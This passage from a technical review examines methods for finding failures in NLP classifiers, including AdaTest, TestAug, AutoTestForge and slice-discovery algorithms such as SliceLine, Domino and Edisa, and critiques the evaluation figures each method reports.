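5. The user reads the top few and accepts those that are valid and on topic. AdaTest can use these in the next prompt.

Each prompt favours the worst results so far, so the search tends to move towards failures. One user who was checking a commercial sentiment model accepted four negative sentences in turn. The model's confidence that the sentence was positive rose from 0 for "This is not good" to 0.28 for a complaint about a pizza that began with "I didn't think", 0.6 for a similar complaint about Thai escargot, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

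A person might well test the model on a complaint about pizza, see it pass and move on, because few people would guess that it could handle that complaint but not one about eggs.

### How many more failures do people find?

Ribeiro and Lundberg asked ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing to test Microsoft's sentiment service and GPT-2, an older language model that suggested the next words of a text. Each person did eight tasks of eight minutes, some with AdaTest and some with CheckList. Every task began with four tests that the model passed. The researchers built a matching interface for CheckList that showed predictions immediately, and they removed invalid tests and near-duplicates before counting.

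Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. In only one case did someone find fewer, by a single test.

In earlier CheckList tests on the same topics, the sentiment service had a failure rate of 4% on a test that included clearly positive statements and 0% on negated positive ones. Participants still found that it classified "Everything was freaking sensational" as negative and "I couldn't wait to leave" as positive. It classified "I really liked this place" correctly but labeled "I really like this place" neutral.

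Both results can be right. CheckList's percentages come from a fixed set of similar sentences, while AdaTest tries many different ones and mainly shows users those the model gets wrong. Even if a model got only 1% of simple sentences wrong, a few hundred suggestions would probably include several failures, and AdaTest would then prompt for more like them.

The second study had 24 participants in the United States with no technical background, half of them progressive and half conservative. They looked for acceptable political statements that the moderation service Perspective would label toxic. For each of two topics, left-wing and right-wing opinions, they spent five minutes writing statements by hand and ten minutes using AdaTest. When writing by hand, they used an improved version of Dynabench, a platform where people try to fool a model, which updated Perspective's prediction after every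 keystroke.

Participants found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. They always used it second, so practice may explain part of the difference. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice multiplied the rate by at most 2.5, based on the improvement between the first and second topics. That would still leave AdaTest with a fourfold advantage.

The researchers then asked six more people whether they could see themselves appropriately posting the statements that represented their own political side. These reviewers approved statements twice as often when the writer shared their side as when the writer was only pretending to. The validity of a test can therefore depend on who writes it and who checks it.

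### Repairing the model and testing it again

AdaTest also has an outer loop for repairs. Developers train the model further on the accepted tests, mixed with some of its original training data, and then search for failures again. They can't rely on the old tests because the model has now been trained on them and may have learned a shortcut for passing them.

A RoBERTa sentiment model, for example, labeled neutral statements about immigration negative, including "I am an undocumented new hire". After more training, it passed these tests. But a new search found that it labeled almost every statement about immigration neutral, even strong opinions such as "I oppose the Muslim ban", which the researchers expected it to label negative. Training on both kinds of statement corrected both problems. Microsoft, where the researchers worked, warns in its account of AdaTest that other shortcuts may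 remain. It also notes that the right label depends on the application. Opposition to a ban is negative if the task is to detect whether a text is for or against something.

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared this process with a single round of training on CheckList examples. They chose six topics on which a RoBERTa sentiment model often failed, and six for a model that detects duplicate questions. For each topic, they either took 50 CheckList examples or started from five examples and repeated AdaTest's loop until failures became hard to find. The loop took three or four rounds on average and produced about 42 tests per topic for duplicate questions and 56 for sentiment. The table shows percentage accuracy after training on all six topics.

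| Test data | Before repair | CheckList examples | AdaTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, ordinary data | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Duplicate questions, PAWS | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment, ordinary data | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| Sentiment, DynaSent | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

PAWS and DynaSent are difficult datasets from other sources. PAWS contains sentence pairs with scrambled word order. After the CheckList repair, the model's score fell by 11.5 points on PAWS, but its ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about as much as after the AdaTest repair. A team that checked only ordinary accuracy would have seen no reason to prefer one repair to the other.

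The repeated searches seem to have mattered as much as the varied sentences, because models trained only on AdaTest's first round also tended to get worse on other topics. One set of examples taught a model that becoming "more patient" means the same as becoming "less irritable". The model then treated "more British" and "less American" as equivalent, until a later round exposed the mistake.

A product team at a large software company had a similar experience with a model that detects tasks in emails and meeting notes. According to Microsoft, the team had spent three months on development, including CheckList tests and extra training examples from GPT-3, and the model's F1 score on new data was 0.66. After about four hours with AdaTest, the score was 0.77, and the gain was almost as large on a second dataset. The team had already learned a lot about its model's weaknesses by then, so AdaTest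 may not explain the whole gain.

### Wrong expectations rise to the top

GPT-3 often writes tests with the wrong expected output. In the *Sensitive* topic, it wrote a test that a model fails by labeling "I am tired of being silenced" negative. But the sentence is negative, and a good model will label it that way with high confidence. The test therefore gets a high failure score and appears near the top of the list, among the real failures.

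Suppose a language model writes 1,000 tests for a task with two labels, and 10% of them expect the wrong label. If the tested model misclassifies 2% of the sentences, it fails 18 of the 900 valid tests. It also fails 98 of the 100 invalid tests, because it classifies those sentences correctly. So 84% of the 116 apparent failures are false alarms. That share grows as the tested model improves, as it does with wrong labels in ordinary test sets.

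This many false alarms are acceptable when a person is looking for bugs. Someone who reads the 116 apparent failures will find 18 real ones, whereas 116 tests chosen at random would contain about two. But the count doesn't measure how often the tested model fails in use, because even after a person removes the false alarms, the remaining failures come from sentences that GPT-3 wrote. With each round, AdaTest steers GPT-3 further towards sentences the tested model gets wrong.

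Comparisons between models have the same problem. An AdaTest session scored both Microsoft's and Google's sentiment services but searched for failures only in Microsoft's. The suggestions tended to expose more failures in Microsoft's, which would happen even if the services were equally good.

Earlier automatic methods also produced many bad tests. Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, asked people to judge tests that four such methods made by changing words in existing sentences. Of these tests, 44% were false alarms, and 85% changed the original meaning or sounded unnatural. One method turned "a frustrating patchwork" into "a sparkling patchwork" and kept the *negative* label. Another changed "100% charged" to "100% indicted" in a question about whether to leave an iPhone plugged in. A model's failure on the second example might be a real error, but users are very unlikely to write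 such a sentence.

### Replacing the human reviewer

AdaTest's users reject bad suggestions before they enter the test suite, though Ribeiro and Lundberg don't say what share they reject. Later methods try to reduce this work. In TestAug, which Yang, Haque and colleagues (2022) describe in *TestAug*, GPT-3 reads a description of a test and three CheckList examples, then writes more. Two of the researchers judged 30 to 50 of the results for each test. The share of valid results ranged from 47% to 100%:

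| What GPT-3 had to write | Valid |
|---|---|
| Two questions that differ because one is about a person's current job and the other about a previous job | 100% |
| A negative sentence with a negated positive word | 91.0% |
| A negative sentence with neutral words between the negation and the positive word | 65.3% |
| Two questions that differ in who did what, such as "Did Sam remember the factory?" and "Was Sam remembered by the factory?" | 47.1% |

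The commercial sentiment services failed 98% to 100% of CheckList's tests on the kind of sentence described in the third row. That kind of sentence also had the lowest valid share among TestAug's sentiment tests. GPT-3 may therefore have been least reliable at writing some of the tests that developers needed most.

The researchers kept GPT-3's output without filtering for tests where a high share of the cases were valid (at least 90% for sentiment and duplicate questions). For most of the others, they trained a classifier to remove invalid cases, which was 87% to 98% accurate. These figures don't support their claim that TestAug "guarantees the correctness" of its cases. Xing and colleagues later found inconsistent labels in TestAug's cases and had to filter them again.

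Yang, Haque and colleagues argue that failure rates on two suites can't be compared, because the suite with the lower rate may still contain more failures. Instead, they trained a model on part of each suite separately and tested it on held-out cases from both. A BERT model that detects duplicate questions failed 36.0% of these cases before this training, 6.2% after training on CheckList's cases and 0.5% after training on TestAug's. Some of TestAug's advantage may come from practice with its style, because the held-out cases included TestAug sentences.

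*SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to suggest where to look for failures but leaves the final tests to people. LLaMA2 7B wrote 100,000 sentences each for sentiment and toxicity classification. LLaMA2 and the smaller models under test then classified the sentences, and the researchers studied the 10,000 on which the models disagreed most. LLaMA2 was 93.0% accurate on standard sentiment data and the better of the two tested models was 92.4% accurate, so either could be wrong when they disagreed. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many disagreements were real errors by the tested models.

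People used these sentences to write templates for 12 sentiment patterns and 8 toxicity patterns. The better sentiment model was right on only 10.17% of cases like "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." This looks like a real weakness because the example is simple and its meaning fairly clear. The expected label is less certain for "I don't think this book is awful", which counts as positive because the task has no neutral label.

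Some of the toxicity tests were worse. The researchers inserted terms from Wikipedia's list of ethnic slurs into 60 harmless sentences and expected the models to call every result toxic. But the list includes "Apple" and "Ann", and one of the sentences was about someone's dog barking, so a model would fail the test if it called "Ann's dog is barking" harmless. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the terms have innocent meanings, but they still report both models' scores of 0% for "Ann".

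The generator sometimes added random characters to its sentences, which led to another test. When the researchers added 60 to 70 such characters to toxic sentences, both models' accuracy was below 6%. With ten, it was 83.7% for one model and 100% for the other. The failures with longer strings would matter to a moderator only if people posted such text, perhaps to avoid detection.

### Voting on the labels

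AutoTestForge uses no human review. A language model writes templates, software fills them in to make test cases, and five small classifiers vote on each case's label. If all five agree with the label, AutoTestForge drops the case as too easy. If three or four agree, it keeps the case. If two or fewer agree, GPT-3.5 rewrites the case. AutoTestForge then adds variations, including misspellings and words swapped to fool a model, and again drops cases where all the classifiers agree with the label.

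Xing and colleagues report average failure rates of 30.89% for sentiment and 34.58% for sentence similarity, roughly twice those on CheckList's and TestAug's cases. But AutoTestForge drops the easy cases, which raises the failure rate even if no model gets worse. Suppose each of the five voters errs on 5% of cases, independently of the others, and all labels are correct. All five would be right on 77% of cases, and AutoTestForge would drop those. The remaining 23% contain all the errors, so each voter's failure rate rises to 22%. Half of the models in the main comparison were also voters, so this effect applies directly to them.

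The method also keeps the cases whose labels are least certain. *SynthAVE* (2026) used votes by language models to check product labels. The voted label was always correct when the vote was unanimous, but it was correct only 65.1% of the time when agreement was below 50%. Voting can also hide a weakness that the models share. If most of them misread a late negation, they will reject a correct label, and GPT-3.5 will rewrite a test that had exposed a real problem.

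The results for larger models suggest that difficulty isn't the only factor. On human-designed sentiment templates, GPT-4o failed 2.16% of cases before AutoTestForge expanded them and 37.38% afterwards. Xing and colleagues suggest that human-designed tests challenge language models more. But the expansion also produced much worse text, according to an automatic classifier of writing quality. Among fully automatic sentiment tests written with Claude 3 Opus, the share rated low-quality rose from 0.71% to 31.91%. The classifier doesn't check labels, so people would have to read a sample of GPT-4o's failures to find out how many were mistakes and how many were sensible answers to bad tests.

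### Newer generators and checkers

Recent audits have found fewer invalid items than TestAug's worst cases, though most concern general benchmarks rather than tests for a single capability. For *BenchBench* (2026), language models wrote 16,669 questions, and 14,893 remained after filtering. Two people audited a sample, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in 5 of 146 items (3.4%). The agreement figures imply that the raters agreed on only one of the five, so even people may miss flaws. Even at this low rate, flawed items could cause more apparent failures than real errors do if a model errs on 2% of valid questions.

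Human writers make mistakes too. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) reports an audit of Korean speech tests in which two annotators had to agree that an item was answerable. In one of the benchmarks, 90.0% of the items written by language models and 89.7% of those written by hand met this standard. All of the items that a program built from recorded facts about the speakers were answerable.

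Many bad tests have a common cause that developers can fix. In *X-Coder* (2026), people checked 150 machine-written programming tasks and found that the expected outputs chosen by vote were correct for 87.3%. Nearly all the wrong ones were empty, which a simple rule could detect. In *MIRROR* (2026), one of the paper's researchers checked 420 items and disagreed with the automatic label on 42. In 40 of these, the software had failed to extract the model's answer correctly. But *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that wrong labels came most often from the way benchmarks were built or verified, such as a rule that rewards an answer for meeting a formal requirement when another answer is better. These faults are harder to spot because the items look normal.

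Developers can also test the checker. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) used a language model to write variants of existing test prompts and an automatic checker to screen them. The researchers used 900 cases with deliberately inserted errors to improve the checker, then tried it on another 3,000 flawed cases. They designed it to reject anything doubtful, even if that meant losing some good tests. This makes sense when new tests are easy to produce, as long as the checker doesn't reject difficult tests as flawed.

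A random sample of a suite's failures is often the most useful thing for people to read. In the example with 116 apparent failures, readers who checked 50 would expect to confirm about eight, and would estimate about 18 real failures in total, give or take ten. They would also need to read some of the tests the model passed, because a model can pass an invalid test by making the same mistake as the generator.

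## Can an algorithm find weak slices that nobody thought to define?

Language models can propose many tests, but someone still has to choose a topic to start from. Slice discovery instead starts from the evaluated model's results on labelled inputs. Some methods try combinations of recorded attributes, such as topic and length. Others group inputs that a neural network represents in similar ways. These methods need no list of attributes, but a person or another program has to work out what the inputs in each group have in common.

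### Searching combinations of attributes

Chung and colleagues built Slice Finder, a tool for data in tables, such as census records. The possible slices form a lattice, with the whole dataset at the top, slices with one condition on the next level, slices with two conditions, such as *topic = cards and negation = yes*, below those, and so on. The lattice soon becomes too large to read through. Twenty attributes with five values each give 100 slices with one condition, 4,750 with two and 142,500 with three.

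Slice Finder prefers slices that are simple and large. It ranks them by the number of conditions (fewest first), then by size, then by effect size:

effect size = √2 × (loss in the slice − loss elsewhere) / √(variance in the slice + variance elsewhere)

An effect size of 1 means that the two average losses are about one standard deviation apart. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the average loss is the error rate, e, and the variance is e(1 − e). The search has four steps:

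1. Compute the effect size of every slice with one condition.
2. Report those that reach a chosen threshold and pass a significance test.
3. Add another condition to the slices that were not reported, skipping any combination that lies inside a reported slice.
4. Repeat until there are enough slices or no combinations left.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 labelled messages and records each one's topic (cards or transfers) and whether it contains a negation. The bank's assistant gets 40% of the negated card messages wrong and 3% of the rest, so it makes 448 errors in total. The lattice has eight slices below the top level. The last column shows a score from a later method, SliceLine.

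| Slice | Messages | Errors | Error rate | Effect size | SliceLine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 4,000 | 268 | 6.7% | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Transfers | 6,000 | 180 | 3.0% | −0.17 | −0.35 |
| Negation | 2,000 | 208 | 10.4% | 0.30 | 1.06 |
| No negation | 8,000 | 240 | 3.0% | −0.30 | −0.33 |
| Cards, negation | 400 | 160 | 40.0% | 1.01 | 6.33 |
| Cards, no negation | 3,600 | 108 | 3.0% | −0.12 | −0.40 |
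| Transfers, negation | 1,600 | 48 | 3.0% | −0.09 | −0.58 |
| Transfers, no negation | 4,400 | 132 | 3.0% | −0.13 | −0.38 |

With a threshold of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in several experiments, no slice with one condition qualifies, so Slice Finder tries pairs of conditions and finds the negated card messages. With a threshold of 0.2, it reports *negation* as a slice and then skips every combination that includes it. The developers then learn that the assistant gets 10.4% of negated messages wrong, but not that it handles negated messages about transfers as well as it handles other messages.

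Slice Finder can also search with a decision tree, which splits the data by one condition at a time. A tree is quick if a few splits are enough, but its slices can't overlap. If it splits on negation first, it can no longer return all card messages as one slice.

Chung and colleagues tested both searches by choosing slices at random, flipping half the labels in them, and checking how many of the affected examples each search recovered. The lattice search did better than the tree on artificial data, and both did much better than k-means, a standard method of grouping similar examples. On the real census data, the lattice search's top five slices were married people (14,065), husbands (12,463), wives (1,406) and two small groups with particular capital gains. The first three describe largely the same people, so the search produced fewer than five separate findings. One of the tree's top five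 slices contained only seven people and was defined by four conditions.

### Scoring every slice

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that Slice Finder's rule of skipping combinations inside a reported slice can hide the slices with the most errors, as it does in the example with a threshold of 0.2. Their method gives every slice a score that combines its error rate and its size:

score = α × (slice error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (1/w − 1)

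The first part rewards a high error rate, and the second penalises slices that contain a small share, w, of the data. The weight α determines how much each part counts. The scores in the table use α = 0.95, as most of the SliceLine experiments do, and the negated card messages score far higher than the two larger slices that contain them.

To find the top slices without examining every combination, SliceLine relies on the fact that adding a condition can only remove members and errors from a slice. It can therefore calculate the highest score that any smaller slice inside a given one could reach. It discards a slice, and everything below it in the lattice, in three cases:

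- The slice has fewer members than a set minimum, by default 1% of the data or 32 examples, whichever is larger.
- The highest possible score is zero or less.
- The highest possible score is no better than those of the top slices found so far.

The formula also limits what SliceLine can find. Rearranging it shows that with α = 0.95, a slice can score above zero only if it contains more than 5.3% of all the model's errors, or at least 24 of the 448 in the example. If 150 messages mention a cash machine and the assistant gets ten of them wrong, SliceLine can discard that slice and every narrower slice within it. This saves a lot of work but rules out rare slices. A slice with 0.1% of queries and an error rate of 30% has only about 1% of all errors if the model gets 3% of the other queries wrong. SliceLine would discard it even if someone had recorded the right attribute, and the default minimum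 size would exclude it anyway. Setting α to 0.5 would be worse, because no slice could then score above zero.

Within those limits, the search is exact up to the number of conditions the user allows, and it is fast. Searching census data for slices with up to three conditions took 5.6 seconds. A dataset of 192 million advertising records had about 75.6 million one-condition slices, but only 209 were large enough to keep. SliceLine searched that dataset for slices with up to six conditions in about 42 minutes on a cluster of 13 machines.

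An efficient search can still leave people with many slices to review. *AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan, 2022) describes a system from Google that also searches a lattice. On census data, the system exhaustively searched 63,861 candidate slices with up to three conditions and returned 303 that were significantly worse than average, even after removing those that lay inside other significant slices. Someone would then have to decide which of the 303 reflect separate problems.

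### Finding attributes in text

Text has no columns to search until someone adds them. Developers can record attributes such as length, topic or the presence of a negation, and then run the same algorithms. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) does this for images, applying SliceLine to recorded facts such as how much of an object is hidden. The search can find combinations that nobody expected, but only among attributes that someone thought to record.

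Treating words as attributes relaxes this restriction. In *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns*, Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues (2023) look for patterns of words that distinguish a model's correct predictions from its errors. With tens of thousands of words, nearly any dataset will contain many such patterns, and many will overlap. Their method, PREMISE, therefore looks for a small set without repetition. It uses the minimum description length principle, which favours the patterns that allow the shortest overall description of the data. A pattern such as "how" with "many" is easy to understand and to turn into a slicing function, but like a keyword search, it can miss messages that describe the same problem in other words.

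### Clustering with embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes to represent an input. Inputs with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings, so an algorithm can group them even if they use different words.

Clustering embeddings doesn't necessarily find weak slices, because inputs can be similar without being equally difficult. In Chung and colleagues' experiments, k-means grouped similar records without using embeddings, and the average effect size of its clusters was about zero. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by clustering inputs on their embeddings, correct labels and model predictions together.

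Domino uses a mixture model, which assumes that each input comes from one of a fixed number of hidden groups. Each group has its own typical embedding, with some spread around it, and its own probabilities for each label and each prediction. Domino chooses these to maximise

Σ over inputs of log Σ over groups of P(group) · P(embedding | group) · P(label | group)^γ · P(prediction | group)^γ

Domino starts with a rough grouping, estimates how likely each input is to belong to each group, updates the groups to fit those estimates, and repeats the last two steps. The weight γ controls how much labels and predictions affect the grouping. If γ is 0, Domino groups inputs only by similarity. If γ is very large, it groups them almost entirely by type of mistake. For example, it might group together all the lost-card messages that the model classified as delivery questions, regardless of how similar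 they are otherwise.

For example, suppose a model classifies a lost-card message as a delivery question. The message fits two groups equally well by embedding and label, but that prediction has a probability of 80% in the first group and 10% in the second. The message is then eight times as likely to belong to the first group with γ = 1, and about a billion times as likely with γ = 10.

Domino can also name its groups if it uses a network that gives images and text comparable embeddings. It averages the embeddings in a group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. The subtraction should leave what is unusual about the group, so the phrase for a group of bird photographs might describe the background instead of just saying "bird".

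Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings that used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, but no text. Each setting had a known weak slice, which was weak because it was rare in the training data, because the model had learned a misleading correlation, or because many of its labels were wrong. Domino identified the known slice in 36% of the settings, while earlier methods identified it in at most 23%. On photographs, the phrase Domino ranked first as a description was the slice's name or a synonym in 34.7% of settings with rare slices, 41.0% with misleading correlations and 39.0% with wrong labels. The right name was among its top ten phrases in about half of the settings.

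The test was easier than real use in some ways. The researchers scored Domino on whichever of its groups best matched the known slice, but a developer wouldn't know which group that was. The main measure covered only the ten inputs that belonged most clearly to a group, so a group could score well and still leave out most of the slice. Some of the models were simulations that made errors at random outside the slice, which removed other weaknesses that might have interfered with the search. On slices caused by misleading correlations, Domino also did worse than a method that simply sorted inputs by their correct and predicted labels.

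Mixture models remain in use for slice discovery. *CB-SLICE* (2026) applies one to a model's scores for concepts that people can recognise. In tests on images of digits, predictions of both the true concepts and the model's predicted concepts were up to about 10 percentage points more accurate when based on these slices than on slices from a simpler linear method.

### Edisa and text classifiers

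Hua, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Discover, Explain, Improve*, brought the approach to text with a method called Edisa and a benchmark called DEIM. Edisa is also a mixture model, but it replaces the correct label with the error distance, the difference between the correct answer and the model's probabilities. Suppose the correct intent is *lost card* and the model gives it a probability of 20%, *delivery* 70% and *billing* 10%. The error distance is then (0.8, −0.7, −0.1). It records which mistake the model made and how confident the model was in it. Edisa maximises

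Σ over inputs of log Σ over groups of P(group) · P(embedding | group)^γ · P(error distance | group)^λ · P(model's probabilities | group)^μ

where γ, λ and μ are weights. Groups in which the model's accuracy falls below a chosen level count as error slices. Edisa can then assign new, unlabelled inputs to groups by averaging over the labels they might have. If an input falls into an error slice, Edisa flags it as a likely mistake.

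DEIM has three parts, which cover nine datasets and three models of the same generation (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA). The datasets include grammatical judgments, film reviews, duplicate questions and toxic comments. The first part, Discover, measures how many of the flagged inputs the model got wrong. Hua and colleagues compared Edisa with Domino and with flagging the same number of inputs, either those on which the model was least confident or a random selection. The table shows averages over the nine datasets.

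| Share of flagged inputs that were errors | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edisa | 63.3% | 57.0% | 51.2% |
| Lowest confidence | 51.3% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| Domino | 50.7% | 46.7% | 37.7% |
| Random | 31.2% | 31.6% | 18.1% |

Most of Edisa's advantage with BERT came from the three toxic-comment datasets, where it beat low confidence by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with about five points on the other six. On the grammar dataset, Edisa flagged 38 of 1,043 sentences, and 24 of those were errors. Low confidence found 21 errors. Judging by the random sample, BERT made roughly 230 errors on that dataset, so Edisa found about a tenth of them.

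The models were also surprisingly weak. Their error rates on film-review sentences, estimated from random samples, were about 22% for BERT and 21% for RoBERTa, but the versions that Ribeiro and colleagues tested had error rates of only 7.3% and 5.2% on the same validation set. Edisa may do worse with better models because it has fewer errors to learn from, which Hua and colleagues suggest as a reason for its lower scores with ELECTRA.

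The second part, Explain, is to work out what the errors in a slice have in common. Hua and colleagues listed 38 features, such as negation, sentence length and mentions of a religion, and tested which were unusually common in each slice. One group of grammar errors involved prepositions. For example, BERT classified "It is Kim whom Sandy relies" as correct. Edisa averaged 21.7 and Domino 20.3 on a scale up to 100, where scores are higher when the errors in a slice share a feature and when errors with the same feature are in the same slice. Neither method came close to putting each linguistic problem in its own slice.

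In another test, half the sentences were errors that shared one feature and the other half were chosen at random. Edisa's average precision was 19.4% and Domino's was 19.1%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the design as described, because flagging every sentence would give a precision of at least 50%.

The third part, Improve, uses the flagged inputs to raise accuracy. Having BERT abstain on them raised its accuracy on the remaining inputs by 4.0 points on average, about two points more than abstaining on the same number of low-confidence inputs. Changing the flagged predictions to another label raised accuracy by 2.8 points for BERT and 2.9 for RoBERTa but lowered it by 0.2 for ELECTRA. When there are only two labels, this change helps only if more than half of the flagged predictions are wrong, and barely more than half of the predictions Edisa flagged for ELECTRA were wrong.

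These gains don't depend on anyone understanding the slices, so they are weak evidence that Edisa helps developers diagnose a problem. The method is also sensitive to its settings. On the grammar data, raising the embedding's weight from 0.15 to 0.5 cut the share of correct flags from 63% to 43%. Hua and colleagues recommend tuning Edisa on at least twice as many labelled examples as there are inputs to check, which is hard to do when slices are rare. Edisa works with models that choose from fixed labels, not with those that write answers.

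DISCERN, which Menon and Srivastava introduced in 2024, describes a text classifier's systematic errors in ordinary language instead of matching them to a fixed list of features. A phrase such as "questions about a payment that hasn't arrived" is easier to check than a list of 40 messages, though it still has to be true of messages outside the list.

### Asking a person which errors belong together

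People can help earlier in the process by deciding which inputs belong to the same slice. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, give the example of GPT-5 wrongly answering that Montreal is further north than London. Perhaps the model associates cold places with the north. To check, an algorithm could suggest a similar question, such as whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris goes north or south. GPT-5 also got this wrong. A person would confirm that both errors follow the same pattern, and the algorithm would use that answer to choose its next suggestion.

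Zhang and colleagues experimented on comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, which already had the necessary annotations. They trained a small classifier to recognise members of a slice from a language model's internal representation of each comment. At each step, the algorithm typically looked up the annotation for the comment whose membership was least certain. On a slice called "disagree", based on readers' reactions, the best classifier correctly judged membership for 85.8% of test comments after training on 250 annotated examples, out of 12,504 available.

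This shows that a well-chosen 2% of the annotations can be enough to train a fairly accurate membership classifier. The researchers defined the slice in advance and the annotations supplied the right answers, so the result doesn't show that the algorithm can discover an unknown weakness. Precision and recall would also be more informative than the 85.8% accuracy, because a program that always answered "no" could score well without finding any members of the slice. It would be right 85% of the time if 15% of comments belonged to the slice, and 98% of the time if 2% did. The 85.8% is the best result from several configurations, and Zhang and colleagues say that this classifier needed careful tuning. A simpler one reached 83.0% with 1,000 annotations.

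The type of slice made a large difference. A few hundred annotations were enough to recognise comments about women or Christians accurately, but in the simpler set-up, accuracy on some reaction-based slices, such as "disagree", hardly improved with fewer than 1,000. Zhang and colleagues suggest that slices with similar vocabulary are easier to identify. If so, such methods will find a topic the model handles poorly more easily than a weakness that depends on grammar or tone and appears across many topics.

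### New kinds of error in conversations

Conversational systems can start to fail in new ways after an update or a change in what users ask. In *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025) tested whether a program could recognise types of error that were missing from its training data. Their method, SEEED, first has a language model summarise the conversation, focusing on what went wrong. It then combines the embeddings of the conversation and the summary and clusters the results. A conversation can partly belong to several clusters, which is useful when error types overlap. If a cluster matches no known type, a language model writes a definition for it. One cluster corresponded to a type that human annotators had called "ignore", for responses that fail to address what the other person said. The model named the cluster "off-topic response" and gave it a very similar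 definition.

The researchers hid between a quarter and three quarters of the error types in three datasets. SEEED correctly assigned 22% to 68% of the conversations with hidden types, compared with about 10% for random guessing. On conversations between people and chatbots, SEEED scored 68% with a quarter of the types hidden, while GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, scored 25%. With three quarters hidden, SEEED scored 50% and GPT-4o scored 49%. GPT-4o had an advantage because its instructions defined every error type, including the hidden ones.

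SEEED sorts errors that someone has already detected. Every conversation in the tests ended with a mistake, and the method needed the total number of error types as input. A team could use it to organise complaints, for example, but would need another way to find failures that nobody reported. The clusters also contain no successful conversations, so the team couldn't calculate an error rate from them.

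### Can people use what the algorithms find?

Most tests of slice discovery check whether an algorithm recovers a slice that researchers already know. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) instead studied how people interpret the slices these algorithms find in image data. People could often find a description that matched most of the images in a slice, but the model did not necessarily do badly on all images that matched the description. Different people also formed different hypotheses from the same slice. The researchers therefore warn against judging an algorithm by how many images in a slice fit a common description, which many earlier evaluations had treated as a sign of success.

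*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared Domino with AdaVision, a tool that works much like AdaTest but for images. A user describes a group, such as "stop sign", and AdaVision retrieves matching pictures from a collection of five billion. The user marks the pictures the model gets wrong, and AdaVision retrieves more like them. GPT-3 suggests other groups to try.

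The comparison covered two image models and six categories of object, including bananas and brooms. AdaVision users and Domino each supplied five descriptions per category. The researchers then collected 50 new pictures for each usable description and counted how often the model failed.

| Average failure rate on new pictures | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |
| Domino, captions from templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
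| Domino, captions from an image-captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |

ResNet-50 failed two to three times as often on the groups people found with AdaVision as on Domino's, and ViT-H/14, the stronger model, failed more than three times as often. When Domino used templates, 61.6% of its captions made no sense or didn't mention the object (for example, "a photo of setup by banana"). With the captioning model, 33.3% had these problems. The failure rates in the table exclude these unusable captions.

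The comparison favoured AdaVision in several ways. Its users could search billions of pictures and test a hypothesis on new ones before settling on a description. Domino had only ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 pictures per category, so a model with 90% accuracy would misclassify only about five pictures of bananas. For each category, the researchers chose the five AdaVision groups with the most failures, and one of the researchers ran the sessions for two of the six categories. They also used Domino's captions as written, whereas a developer might look at the pictures in a group and write a better description. The results show that automatic descriptions from a small set of errors often fail on new data, but they don't show how well people could have done with Domino's groups.

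In a separate study, 40 people searched for failures with the full version of AdaVision and with one that didn't adapt to the mistakes they had marked. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full version. Twelve of them found at least two different weaknesses with it, compared with one person using the simpler version. People did the searching in both versions, so the feedback from earlier failures helped, as well as having a person involved.

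### Why a coherent group may have no useful cause

One of Domino's captions described a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom. The description makes sense, and new pictures that match it are easy to find, but ViT-H/14 failed on only about 10% of them. The caption described something the errors had in common but didn't explain why the model made them.

A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the bank's assistant makes 40 errors on 1,000 messages, and a clustering algorithm puts 12 of them in a group about travel. This looks like a weakness because 30% of the errors share a topic. But the error rate for a property also depends on how common it is among all the inputs:

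error rate with the property = overall error rate × (property's share of errors / property's share of all inputs)

If 28% of all messages are about travel, the error rate on them is 4% × 30/28, or 4.3%, hardly more than the overall rate. The errors form a coherent group mainly because many customers write about travel. To see this, developers have to look at the messages the assistant handled correctly, which a list of errors leaves out.

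Even when a slice's error rate is really higher, its description may suggest the wrong cause. Suppose the assistant gets 12% of travel messages wrong because it misreads amounts in foreign currencies. Training it on more messages about hotels and flights would do little to fix this, and it would still fail on messages about buying from a foreign website.

A search can flag a slice because many of its labels are wrong, even when the model's answers are better than the labels. Domino's tests included mislabeled slices by design. Training the model to match wrong labels would make it worse. If annotators disagree about where one intent ends and another begins, developers may need to revise the list of intents before they change the model.

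A description is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. Developers can turn it into a slicing function that collects new inputs, including those the model gets right. If the description is hard to express as a rule, a language model can select the inputs, as in SemSlicer, a tool by Yang and colleagues. Once the new inputs confirm a high error rate, developers can change only the suspected cause. In the travel example, they could replace the foreign amounts with amounts in pounds. If the assistant then answers correctly, the currencies are a likely cause. If it makes the same mistakes, the developers need another explanation before they collect training data.

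## How are slices made for general-purpose language models?

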